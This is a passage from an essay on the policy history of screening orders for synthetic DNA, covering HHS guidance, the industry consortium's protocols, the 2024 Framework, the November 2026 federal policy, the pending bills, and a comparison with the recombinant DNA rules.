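Their evidence on coverage came largely from the IGSC, the industry consortium. The J. Craig Venter Institute (2015) estimated that the consortium's seven members made up about 80 percent of the double-stranded DNA industry, and said that many, but not all, other suppliers also followed the guidance.

The 80 percent figure is uncertain. At its launch in 2009, the consortium said its five members had 80 percent of worldwide gene synthesis capacity. In 2017 DiEuliis and colleagues gave the same figure for eleven members, but as a share of the market. The figure may have stayed the same because the new members were small or the rest of the industry grew just as fast, but people may also have been repeating an old estimate.

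Even if the figure was right, it showed only that companies that had promised to screen made most of the world's synthetic genes. It did not measure the share of orders they screened properly. According to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a company had to demonstrate its screening to join the IGSC but never had to pass another test. DiEuliis and colleagues noted that nobody knew how many orders companies flagged or how many they referred to the authorities.

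Carter and Friedman were more worried about the next five years than the last five, because the price of making DNA was falling while the cost of screening an order stayed about the same. From IGSC reports, they estimated that screening sequences and following up the hits took 1.5 to 3 percent of a company's total costs. If a company spends $2 of every $100 on screening, and its other costs fall from $98 to $9.80, screening's share rises from 2 percent to about 17 percent. Much of the expense was hard to reduce through automation, because most of the money spent on sequence screening went to ambiguous orders that a highly trained person had to judge. A foreign competitor that did not screen would avoid the cost.

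Carter and Friedman proposed two ways to strengthen the guidance. The government could supply a curated database of sequences of concern, which would reduce the number of ambiguous hits. It could also require federal grantees and contractors to buy double-stranded DNA only from companies that followed the guidance. The government's biosecurity advisers had recommended this requirement in 2006, but nobody had acted on it. Carter and Friedman thought it would give companies a strong incentive to follow the guidance, since federally funded researchers made up a very large share of American customers.

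DiEuliis, Carter and their colleagues later suggested a stronger version in which grantees could buy only from IGSC members. Suppliers would then have had to join a private consortium to sell to most American scientists. Small suppliers already suspected that the consortium's founders would ignore their interests, and this proposal would also have let the founders control their competitors' access to customers.

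### Horsepox and the 2020 comments

In January 2018 the Canadian virologist David Evans and colleagues published their synthesis of horsepox virus, which is related to the smallpox virus but was not a regulated agent. Epstein and colleagues write that this work led the government and the industry to consider how to strengthen screening. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) began a review of the guidance that year, and HHS held several meetings, but the effort lapsed. HHS restarted it on 26 August 2020 by publishing 25 questions for public comment.

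The replies showed that opinion had moved a long way in ten years. Commenters broadly agreed that the screening window should shrink from 200 base pairs to 40 or 50 and that screening should cover every type of synthetic oligonucleotide. They generally wanted to screen for more than regulated agents, but warned that it would be hard to decide which other sequences to include. Most wanted to keep the best-match method.

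HHS had expected the best-match method to make companies' results consistent, but commenters reported that companies were applying the guidance inconsistently because the government maintained no list of sequences for them to use. They also thought that the official database HHS had rejected in 2010 had become possible. Screening, they said, had grown markedly as a share of the cost of making oligonucleotides, as Carter and Friedman had forecast. Companies that pay for screening have a reason to stress its cost, but the report is easy to believe because the reasoning behind the forecast was simple.

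HHS published a draft revision in April 2022. It covered DNA and RNA of 50 nucleotides or more, and shorter pieces in large quantities. It defined a sequence of concern as one that contributes to disease or toxicity, whether or not it comes from a regulated agent. Many commenters praised the wider scope, but several found the definition ambiguous. Some wanted a central database, while others worried that publishing one would give dangerous information to people who might misuse it.

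### What HHS changed in 2023

On 13 October 2023, HHS published the final text, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, which was still voluntary.

| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Double-stranded DNA | DNA and RNA, single- or double-stranded |
| Screening window | 200 base pairs | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 within three years |
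| Sequences of concern | Best match to a select agent or, for foreign orders, an agent on the Commerce Control List | Best match to an agent on either list and, as soon as practical, any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity |
| Who should act | Anyone who makes double-stranded DNA and distributes it to customers | Suppliers, resellers, research institutions, individual users and makers of benchtop synthesis machines |
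| Record keeping | Eight years | At least three years, and longer if this is not an undue burden |

HHS initially kept the window at 200 nucleotides and recommended that companies move to 50 by October 2026, though summaries often give the new window as 50, as Epstein and colleagues do in their comparison of the two editions. The shorter window also reduces the protein comparison from 66 amino acids to 16. It requires only modestly more computing, since an order of 600 nucleotides contains 551 overlapping stretches of 50, compared with 401 of 200. False alarms are a bigger problem, because a shorter stretch carries less information about where it came from.

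In its 2023 guidance, HHS asked companies "at a minimum" to screen material of 200 nucleotides or longer. This wording was in one respect weaker than that of the 2010 edition, because a company could read it as exempting a 150-base-pair gene fragment that the earlier edition covered. HHS presumably wanted to spare sellers of oligonucleotides, which the guidance covered for the first time, from having to screen all their short products immediately. To limit the effect of the exemption, it encouraged companies to check whether short pieces ordered by the same customer could together form a sequence of concern.

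HHS also put off the hardest part of the new definition, saying that companies should treat dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms as sequences of concern "as soon as it is practical to do so". It acknowledged that a database of such sequences might not exist yet and encouraged industry groups to develop one. In the meantime, each organisation was to define and document its own criteria. The trigger that commenters had called ambiguous in the draft therefore still depended on each company's judgement, and two careful companies could reach different conclusions.

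A laboratory that owns a benchtop synthesis machine can make DNA without placing an order, so no supplier sees the sequence. HHS recommended that manufacturers sell the machines only to customers whose legitimacy they had verified, build in screening and user authentication, and keep a log of what each machine made. Commenters on the draft had pointed out that a manufacturer would need to keep track of a machine for as long as it was in use. The final guidance suggested ways to do this, such as designing the machine to require chemicals that only the manufacturer sells and checking the customer at each purchase.

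The change relaxed the record-keeping standard. A company that follows the new minimum could destroy its records five years before the deadline for prosecutors to bring charges.

### What the industry had done first

Some of these changes had appeared in the IGSC's rules several years earlier. On 19 November 2017, the consortium published version 2 of its Harmonized Screening Protocol. By then it had the shared database of regulated pathogens it had been compiling in 2009, and version 2 required annual updates to it. Version 2 also allowed members to use matching methods other than best match and required a person to interpret ambiguous hits. In May 2020, three months before HHS asked for comments, version 2.1 added a recommendation to screen oligonucleotide pools, which are mixtures of many different short sequences. HHS extended its own guidance to single-stranded DNA in 2023.

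Version 2 also tightened the customer test. Members promised to supply sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins only to researchers in "bona fide" government laboratories, universities and non-profit institutes, or in industrial laboratories demonstrably doing legitimate research. Epstein and colleagues say that HHS later incorporated the term "bona fide" into the 2023 guidance, which recommends that only people with a "legitimate, bona fide, and peaceful purpose" obtain sequences of concern.

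The IGSC may well have influenced this wording, but the phrase alone is weak evidence, because the statute on biological agents, which HHS had already consulted for its record-keeping period, also makes an exception for "bona fide research" and other peaceful purposes. The tests were different too. The consortium asked mainly what kind of institution the customer belonged to, while HHS asked about the purpose and listed evidence that could support it, such as publications, grant numbers, a research plan or the name of a biosafety officer.

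In September 2024 the consortium published version 3 of the protocol to align it with the 2023 guidance and the White House rules that followed. Version 3 kept some requirements that HHS had relaxed, so a company could satisfy HHS and still fall short of the protocol. Members still had to keep every screening result for at least eight years. They could not sell DNA from regulated pathogens to a reseller unless the reseller identified the final users and showed that those users complied with the rules. Version 3 also advised members to consider whether a customer seemed knowledgeable and consistent about the work, and to employ people who could understand the customer's answers.

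### Maryland and California

Two states tried to use public purchasing to promote gene synthesis screening before the federal government did. Maryland's HB 1256, introduced in February 2021, would have required the state health department to write screening guidelines, certify suppliers and review their compliance. A supplier operating without a certificate would have faced a penalty of up to $1,000 a day, and recipients of state resources could have bought synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers.

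Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security testified for the bill. Pam Kasemeyer, for the Maryland Tech Council, testified against it, arguing that the matter needed federal regulation, not "a patchwork of state laws". The sponsors withdrew the bill that April before a floor vote. Gammack, who supports compulsory federal screening, makes the same point about a more recent California bill, AB 1864, warning that customers could easily get around differing state rules.

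California's AB 1963, signed in August 2022, was far less ambitious. It required the California State University system, and asked the University of California, to develop guidance on buying synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from suppliers with safeguards against misuse. The universities were to consider adopting the IGSC's screening criteria as part of their standards.

Maryland would have had to employ people to write a standard and inspect companies against it, whereas California could use an existing standard and leave the checking to others. California's law therefore brought a private threshold into state purchasing at almost no cost, but only as something to consider, and it did not bind any DNA company. Maryland's bill would have done much more to find out whether suppliers screened, but it also gave the industry much more to oppose.

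### A funding condition based on attestations

On 30 October 2023, 17 days after HHS published its voluntary guidance, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. The order treated the combination of AI and biotechnology as a pressing security risk. It directed OSTP to write a framework encouraging suppliers to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, and directed agencies that fund life-science research to require recipients to buy from compliant suppliers as a condition of funding.

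OSTP released the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 29 April 2024 and revised it that September. Federally funded researchers would have to comply from 26 April 2025. A supplier, or a manufacturer of benchtop machines, had to:

- state publicly or on request that it followed the Framework;
- screen orders for sequences of concern;
- verify the legitimacy of customers who ordered such sequences or bought benchtop machines;
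- report potentially illegitimate orders;
- keep records for at least three years;
- protect its data and computer systems.

Most of this came from the 2023 guidance, but the Framework also covered contract research organisations, shared university facilities and laboratories that customers operate remotely. It postponed the stricter screening to 2026, when suppliers would have to use a 50-nucleotide window, look for short pieces that could together form a sequence of concern, and try to screen for dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms.

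According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025), a researcher could comply either by finding a statement of adherence on the supplier's website or by asking the supplier for one. The researcher did not have to investigate the supplier. The centre maintained a list of suppliers that had made such statements.

Twist Bioscience (2024), a DNA synthesis company, issued its statement on 16 September 2024 in a letter signed by its chief executive, Emily Leproust. The company attested that it met all the Framework's requirements, and listed screening, customer checks, reporting, record keeping and information security. It promised that if it stopped complying, it would notify federally funded customers and agencies that had received the statement within 72 hours of the change. The promise gives customers something to hold the company to, but the only outside check the letter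 mentions is a certification for information security, which does not cover whether the company recognises dangerous sequences.

A company could also make such a statement in good faith without screening very well. Epstein and colleagues report that Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies about their practices in 2024. The companies treated every purchase as potentially dangerous until they had checked it, but their methods varied in sensitivity and in how they were monitored, which Kane and Parker attributed to a lack of standardised oversight. Two companies could both truthfully claim to screen for sequences of concern yet flag different orders. A customer who wanted DNA needed only the statement, and so had little reason to ask further questions.

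The condition still seemed likely to reach much of the market. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) estimated that the federal government funded 75 percent of life-science research, and described the Framework as a significant step forward. However, the estimate covers research, not DNA purchases.

### The narrower definition of September 2024

The April version of the Framework covered any sequence found only in a regulated agent, while the September version covered a gene from a regulated agent only if it was known to contribute to disease or toxicity. If a laboratory ordered a gene of unknown function that occurs only in the anthrax bacterium, the supplier would have had to investigate under the April text but not under the September one. Both versions covered anthrax toxin genes.

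Epstein and colleagues attribute the change to stakeholder feedback and call it a significant break, because in both 2010 and 2023 HHS had included all sequences unique to regulated agents. American export controls on genes had long been limited in much the same way as the September text.

The feedback is understandable, since companies had to pay experts to review hits on genes with no known function. In mid-2024 an IGSC working group also complained that governments had not made clear how to treat such genes. A narrower trigger for review would let experts spend their time on genes that evidence suggests are dangerous.

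The drawback was that unknown genes became exempt until somebody showed that they were harmful. A company could decide most cases under the old rule by checking a sequence's closest relatives, but the new rule required somebody to judge whether the evidence linking a gene to disease was good enough. OSTP did not list the genes that qualified, but it offered three criteria for deciding: scientific evidence of harm to humans or animals, how likely people were to recognise the sequence as a candidate for misuse, and how easily they could misuse it.

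### British guidance and an international standard

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published screening guidance on 8 October 2024. It resembles the American guidance but treats a sequence as one of concern only if it both contributes to disease, virulence or toxicity and is a best match to an agent that British law regulates. Suppliers should ask customers to update their details every 18 months and, for some organisms, to prove they are legally authorised to hold the sequence.

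Companies can also follow an international standard, ISO 20688-2, *Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis* (2024). It mainly covers the quality of synthetic genes and applies only to double-stranded DNA. It also includes screening for harmful sequences of 50 base pairs or more, and did so well before HHS expected American suppliers to screen for sequences that short. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, points out that both this standard and the IGSC protocol are voluntary and that many companies do not follow them.

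### The missing verification tools

Executive Order 14110 called for verifiable screening and assigned the work to two agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to produce specifications for effective screening, best practices for managing databases of dangerous sequences, technical guides, and methods for assessing whether a supplier conformed. The Department of Homeland Security was to develop ways to evaluate and stress-test screening systems, and to recommend improvements every year.

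Neither agency had finished any of these by January 2025, when President Trump rescinded the order. NIST had made some progress. It led the American delegation to the group that wrote the ISO standard, and it worked with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium to ask companies and others how to verify conformity. The consortium's 2025 report included a draft NIST guide for suppliers.

The industry had not produced a common test set either. The IGSC working group proposed one so that companies could compare their screening systems. It wanted to start with the IGSC's database of regulated pathogens, because nobody had settled which sequences from other organisms belonged in the test. In 2024 the group became a separate body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium. By June 2026 it had published a plan for reaching agreement on sequences of concern, but no test sets or standards.

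The Framework outlasted the order that created it, so agencies were still due to enforce the purchasing rule in April 2025, relying only on suppliers' own statements. The Framework also had no basis in statute. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged Congress to write the funding requirement into law, because companies would have less reason to invest in screening if each new administration could change the rule.

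## 2025 to 2026: the funding condition is withdrawn, rewritten and given penalties

The Framework's purchasing rule was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, three months after President Trump rescinded the order behind it. On 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". ASPR then announced on its website that federal agencies would revise or replace the Framework to comply with the new order. The agencies had until early August 2025, but the White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late by NTI's count.

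### Eighteen months without a settled rule

Accounts differ on what applied in the meantime. ChinaTalk wrote in September 2026 that the administration had "nixed" the Framework. But Eurofins Genomics, a DNA supplier, still attested to the Framework in a September 2025 notice, *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, and told customers to expect stricter screening of oligonucleotides from October 2026. Less than two weeks before the stricter screening was due, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, also treated it as binding.

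The Framework's text remained in place until the White House replaced it, but agencies had orders to replace it, so grantees had little reason to expect enforcement. Suppliers also had HHS's 2023 guidance, which recommended the same 50-nucleotide window from the same month, and IGSC members had their own protocol. Neither was legally binding. The laws on select agents and exports still applied, but they did not require screening.

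The October step would have changed what suppliers looked for as well as the length of the window. Companies could use any screening software, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explained, but from 13 October 2026 they would also have had to look for sequences that were dangerous because of what they did, even if they resembled nothing on a government list. Ram noted that the government had promised to issue guidance on this before the deadline but had not done so.

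The White House replaced the Framework 23 days after the deadline. Companies that had prepared for October had at least moved towards meeting the new 50-nucleotide rule, but those that had waited apparently lost nothing. This gave companies a reason to put off investing in screening, as ARI had warned.

### What the November 2026 policy requires

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) is still a funding condition. It applies to anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another recipient. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in *Science*, the government will phase the policy in over 340 days. That puts the last deadline in October 2027.

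For example, a university laboratory with a federal grant that orders a gene of 600 nucleotides after that date may buy it only from a certified "Adherent Supplier". The supplier must verify the customer and run the order through a screening system that NIST has verified. NIST's list and algorithm determine whether the gene contains a sequence of concern. If the system flags the order, it reports the order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier also investigates and reports any concern it cannot resolve. It then keeps its records for at least eight years.

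If the laboratory makes the gene on its own benchtop machine, the machine must not run the job unless a verified screener has authorised it. NTI reports that the policy allows limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. The 2024 Framework dealt with the sale of these machines, which left a gap once a legitimate buyer had one.

Violators of the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years and may now also be liable for fraud. The policy ties compliance to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue anyone who obtains its money by making false claims. Private whistleblowers can also sue on the government's behalf and share in the proceeds, so a university that falsely certifies its purchases could face a suit brought by one of its own employees.

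Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes almost the same penalties in a July 2026 policy on experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. That policy moves away from lists of pathogens and directs institutions to assess the risks of all their life-science research, whereas the DNA screening policy gives suppliers an official list and algorithm to replace their own assessments.

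### Industry's procedure and the government's judgement

The last column of the table shows which parts of the new policy come from industry practice and which replace the industry's judgement with the government's.

| | 2024 Framework | November 2026 policy | Origin of the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of suppliers | Suppliers attest to their own compliance | Suppliers need certification | Replaces industry's judgement |
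| Screening software | The supplier's choice, with NIST standards where available | A screener that NIST has verified | Replaces industry's judgement |
| Sequences of concern | Suppliers apply a written definition | NIST maintains a list and an algorithm | Replaces industry's judgement |
| Length | 200-nucleotide window, falling to 50 in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more | Partly industry practice, since IGSC members have screened every gene order since 2009 |
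| Customer checks | For sequences of concern and benchtop machines | Suppliers verify customers | Industry practice since the early 2000s |
| Reporting | Suppliers report potentially illegitimate orders | Suppliers report unresolved concerns, and screeners report flagged orders | Supplier reports follow industry practice, while screener reports are a government addition |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years | Industry practice since 2009 |
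| Benchtop machines | Checks on the buyer | The machine refuses jobs without a screener's authorisation | Government addition, which HHS had recommended in a milder form in 2023 |
| Penalties | Compliance is a condition of funding | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility and liability for fraud | Government addition |

Blue Heron and its competitors developed most of this procedure themselves. The government has also returned to the industry's eight-year record-keeping period, though officials may have done so because they reconsidered the statute of limitations rather than to match the industry.

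The main change is that NIST's list and algorithm replace the supplier's judgment about which matches to exempt. Under the Framework, a supplier could identify a match to a regulated agent as an "exempted sequence" if it posed no known risk of disease or toxicity. Once every screener uses NIST's list and algorithm, the result should no longer depend on which supplier the customer uses.

Direct reporting also reduces a company's discretion. Until now, the authorities mostly learned of an order only if an employee decided it was suspicious. A federal office that receives flags from every screener could notice one customer trying several suppliers, which is part of what George Church wanted from a clearinghouse in 2004. But most flagged orders are legitimate, so the FBI may receive many reports about vaccine researchers. Much will depend on the procedures and timing, which NIST has to standardise.

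NTI and 王 both describe the figure of 50 nucleotides as a minimum length, below which a supplier need not screen. This revives an old argument, since HHS dropped a similar minimum of 200 base pairs in 2010. The new minimum is much lower, so it exempts far less, and many oligonucleotides must be screened. But it still depends on what is practical to screen, because sequences just under 50 nucleotides are not necessarily harmless.

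### The work assigned to NIST

Before the policy takes full effect, NIST has to write the standards, build the list and algorithm, verify the screeners and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. It had almost 15 months to write specifications under the Biden order and did not finish. It now has about 11 months for a bigger job, and its duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but 王 quotes him as doubting that the money will arrive. If only a few suppliers have certificates by October 2027, agencies will have to postpone the rule or leave their grantees with few places to buy DNA.

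The policy also creates work for researchers' institutions. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects it to add greatly to their biosafety officers' workload. By late November, CITI Program, a company that trains research staff, was encouraging institutions in its guide *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* to assess the effects before the purchasing deadlines.

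AI-designed sequences weaken list-based screening. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in *Science* in which some AI-redesigned proteins evaded suppliers' software in computer tests, although screening companies shipped fixes before publication. NIST's certificates will therefore go out of date unless it keeps changing the tests. The White House is required to review the policy only every four years, which is far too slow to keep the tests current.

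NIST can build on the work of its programme on biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acids, which has published a comparison of existing screening tools. Hopkins describes NIST's benchmarks as "maturing" and "capability-based", meaning that they measure what a tool can detect, not which method it uses. Unlike a supplier's attestation, a common test can show a buyer which company is more likely to catch a dangerous order. But the result depends on the test set, and a high score on well-known pathogens would be weak evidence that a tool can detect unfamiliar designs.

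### Why companies asked for binding rules

"Companies do not usually ask the government to regulate them," Gammack writes. "Synthetic DNA providers do." He calls the IGSC's protocol useful but largely an honour system. Companies that follow it delay some orders and occasionally turn a customer away, which puts them at a disadvantage. The White House accepted the argument, noting in the preamble to its policy that responsible firms have had to compete with those that skip safeguards.

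Gammack also repeats the consortium's claim that its protocol followed the HHS guidance, which is true only of the protocol's later revisions. A company asking Congress for a mandate has some reason to prefer this account, because a rule that began with the government sounds less like one that an industry wrote for its competitors.

Support for a law soon spread beyond the industry. An open letter published on 3 June 2026 called on Congress to act that session to require screening and record keeping. GEN's *Open Letter* lists life-science researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials among the signatories. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the Nobel laureate David Baker. The signatories called the letter "a rare moment of agreement across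 stakeholders that are often at odds".

The signatories mainly argued that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept most people from making biological weapons. The Decoder notes that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. If more people know what to do with dangerous DNA, controlling who can get it becomes more important.

This is a sound argument, but the AI executives' signatures add less to it than their prominence suggests. As ChinaTalk points out, screening mainly burdens DNA suppliers and costs AI developers little. Gammack's support is more informative about cost, because his own company would have to pay. Both he and the AI executives have an interest in the outcome, so the biosecurity researchers' signatures are better evidence of whether screening is worthwhile.

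### The bills in Congress and California

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026, joined by Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes its main provisions. The Secretary of Commerce would require suppliers to screen orders and customers. NIST would run a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools. The government would review its existing biosecurity powers, plan how to fill the gaps and begin carrying out the plan.

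The bill would bind suppliers directly, whoever their customers were. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the bill, says it would cover every supplier selling to American customers and set up audits and adversarial tests. The article also mentions a separate bipartisan bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which would give NIST further work.

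Fleetwood's *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, a hostile account in a partisan newsletter, quotes penalties of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation. Both exceed the maximum fines for breaking the select agent regulations. Fleetwood also quotes a clause under which the new regulations would "supplant" voluntary federal guidelines, sixteen years after HHS first issued its screening guidance.

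The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced later, on 31 August, and referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). It is probably the bill by the Republican August Pfluger and the Democrat Chrissy Houlahan that ChinaTalk describes as narrower than the Senate bill.

Neither bill had passed by 12 November, when NTI urged their sponsors to combine them. NTI wanted the combined bill to cover resellers and makers of benchtop machines as well as suppliers, and to require the Commerce Department to write binding rules within a year and review them every two years. It wanted the bill enacted early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

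California's AB 1864 would impose similar requirements within the state. Industry objections to state rules, like those to Maryland's bill in 2021, can be hard to interpret because a company might object whether it wants a strict national law or no law at all. Its motive becomes clear only when there is a national bill to support or oppose. Major synthesis companies have now endorsed a national bill, which makes their complaint about state laws more credible.

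### Cost, small suppliers and private customers

A binding rule stops careless companies from undercutting careful ones, but suppliers will probably pass much of the cost of screening on to laboratories. An official list could reduce that cost, as Carter and Friedman argued in 2015. If NIST's algorithm resolves more of the ambiguous orders, companies will need less of their experts' time. However, certification and testing add new costs that a list won't remove.

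Those costs favour large suppliers. If certification and a verified screener cost $100,000 a year, for example, a company with sales of $100 million would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, and one with sales of $1 million would spend 10 percent. Small suppliers had the same worry about the IGSC protocol in 2009. Hopkins recommends expanding the American third-party screening industry. Small suppliers could then buy screening as a service instead of building their own systems.

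A free, open-source screening tool would also make compliance cheaper if NIST verified it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit funder that has just hired Tessa Alexanian, one of the tool's developers. Public certification is also fairer to small firms than the 2017 proposal that grantees should buy only from IGSC members, because a supplier would not need its competitors' permission to qualify. But companies that sell verified screeners would gain a market that the government had created, and would have their own reasons to lobby over the standards.

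The policy's most obvious gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. The White House wants agencies to apply the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for doing this. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will screen all customers anyway. This is plausible for a supplier with both federally and privately funded customers, which may find one procedure simpler to run than two. A supplier that sells only to private customers has no such reason to screen, and a customer with bad intentions would look for such a supplier.

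Certification could even help a malicious customer find a supplier that might let an order through, since grantees must be able to find out which suppliers are certified, and anyone else can then see which are not. Monrad and colleagues want policies to preserve enough uncertainty to prevent this. That aim is hard to combine with a certificate that only some of the market needs. A law covering every supplier would largely remove the conflict.

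Other gaps would remain under any of these rules. Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told *Science* that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She also said that the policy covers only newly sold benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old ones. Monrad and colleagues call secure benchtop machines necessary to their strategy, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on the problem full time. They add that new ways of assembling genomes from short oligonucleotides have made gene-length screening insufficient by itself.

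Fleetwood objects instead that the Senate bill would give the government power over the sequences scientists need for vaccines as well as those that could start a pandemic. He is right that these are often the same sequences, so a badly run system could delay urgent research. But suppliers have been checking such orders for two decades and filling the legitimate ones, as Blue Heron did with the Lujo virus genes in 2009. His objection is a good argument for fast decisions and an appeals process, which HHS declined to create in 2010, but a weaker one against screening itself.

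Sentinel Bio's 2030 goals would provide a way to judge the results. The organization wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. For years people had cited the IGSC's 80 percent market share as evidence that voluntary screening worked. The 90 percent goal is more demanding, because a company cannot count toward it just by joining a consortium or signing a statement.

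### Suppliers abroad

Gronvall also noted that American rules have limited reach. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis suppliers, and a customer whom American companies refuse might try one of them. The estimate counts companies, so it does not show how much of the world's synthetic DNA the Chinese suppliers make.

Hopkins expects access to the American market to have some of the effect of a treaty. Foreign suppliers that want to sell to federally funded laboratories will need certification, and once they have paid for a verified screener, they may use it for all their customers. This would not influence suppliers with no American business.

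She also examines parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Unlike the British guidance, the proposed EU Biotech Act and New Zealand's bill could create legal duties. Those duties need not depend on who funds the customer, as the American policy does. The EU would have much more influence over foreign suppliers than New Zealand would, because few large companies would want to lose the European market, and because it is home to several of the German firms that wrote the first industry code. New Zealand's market is far smaller, and a foreign supplier could more easily stop selling there than change its procedures.

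None of this would reach a Chinese company that sells mainly in China. ChinaTalk therefore proposes putting screening on the agenda of the AI talks between the US and Chinese governments. It argues that screening is narrow and relatively easy to verify, and that neither side has a strong reason to oppose it. Verification would be easier if both countries tested their suppliers the same way, but the United States has only just told NIST to start.

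## Which conditions made the private thresholds last

A private threshold counts as lasting if its trigger, its procedure or its authors' authority to judge entered the public rules and then survived a revision or a change of government. The procedures mostly lasted in both histories, while the numbers mostly did not.

The NIH Guidelines still grade laboratories on a four-step scale, as the Asilomar scientists did in 1975, and a committee at the researcher's institution still reviews the work. The level required for a given experiment changed much more. NIH had lowered it for most experiments by 1981 and later cut the three grades of biological containment to two. Some bans also disappeared. In 1976 NIH prohibited the release of engineered organisms into the environment, but the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology* describes a later period when researchers were ready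 to begin such releases and other federal agencies shared the oversight.

In gene synthesis, a supplier checks the customer, compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and investigates any match. Blue Heron worked this way in the early 2000s, and the routine has since lasted through two editions of federal guidance and two funding conditions written under presidents of different parties. Over the same period, the screening window fell from 200 nucleotides to 50, and the record-keeping period went from eight years to three and back to eight.

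NIH took much of the authority to judge recombinant DNA experiments from individual scientists in 1976, then handed most of it to their institutions within five years. In gene synthesis, authority moved toward the government instead. DNA suppliers judged which sequences were dangerous until November 2026, when the White House told NIST to maintain the list.

Seven conditions might explain why some parts lasted and others did not.

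| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Gene synthesis | Part in making the threshold last |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government already has a lever | NIH grants | Research grants and the select agent list | Necessary for a binding national rule |
| Evidence can move the threshold up or down | Yes, from December 1978 | Slowly | Probably necessary when the threshold starts as a guess |
| A public body owns the text and revises it | NIH, since 1976 | HHS and the White House for the federal texts, the IGSC for its own | Helpful, though regular upkeep matters more than ownership |
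| Most of the field already complies | Yes, by NIH's account | Yes, by the industry's estimates | Helpful |
| An outsider can check whether the threshold is met | For laboratories, less so for judgements | Barely, until NIST starts testing | Helpful, and needed for penalties |
| A stricter law or a patchwork of local laws threatens | From 1975 to about 1978 | After 2004, and again from 2021 | Helpful at the start, incidental later |
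| Companies want their rivals bound | Little sign of it | Strongly, by 2026 | Incidental to lasting, helpful for wider coverage |

### A lever the government already had

NIH made its version of the Asilomar rules compulsory for grantees sixteen months after the conference. It could do so because it already had the power to withhold their grants. It had no comparable power over drug companies, and most observers expected Congress to provide it. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that some federal law would come, and Time's *Doomsday* predicted that it would cover industrial laboratories. Every bill failed, and the companies stayed outside the compulsory rules.

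This is about as close to a controlled comparison as either history offers. Grantees and companies faced the same hazards, thresholds and agency, but only grantees ended up bound nationwide. The comparison isn't perfect, because companies also had trade secrets to protect, but the agency had no grants to withhold from them, and that is enough to explain the difference. Cambridge and other places used their own legal powers to bind companies.

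The US government's biosecurity advisers recommended a purchasing condition for synthetic DNA in 2006, but the White House did not write one until 2024, so the government left this leverage unused for 18 years. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler et al., 2024) reported that still no country legally required screening.

Mehta and Hopkins explain the timing with John Kingdon's "multiple streams" theory, in which policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide. On this account, the voluntary protocols supplied the solution before the other two conditions were in place. The evidence is a count of federal actions on screening, which rose from three between 2006 and 2018 to 18 in the four years from 2022. The count includes letters, reports and bills that never passed, so it shows that officials were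 paying more attention to screening, but not that they were making more rules.

Basing a private threshold on an existing legal list also helps, because nobody has to agree again on what is dangerous. But the threshold then inherits the list's omissions. Leaving the SARS virus off the select agent list spared researchers the licensing rules, but that was a poor reason not to check who was ordering the virus's genes.

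### Checks by outsiders

How easily a threshold could be checked did not decide whether it lasted. Any competent laboratory could test a strain against the EK2 standard for weakened organisms, yet the scale it belonged to shrank, while the vaguer principle of matching containment to estimated risk is still in force.

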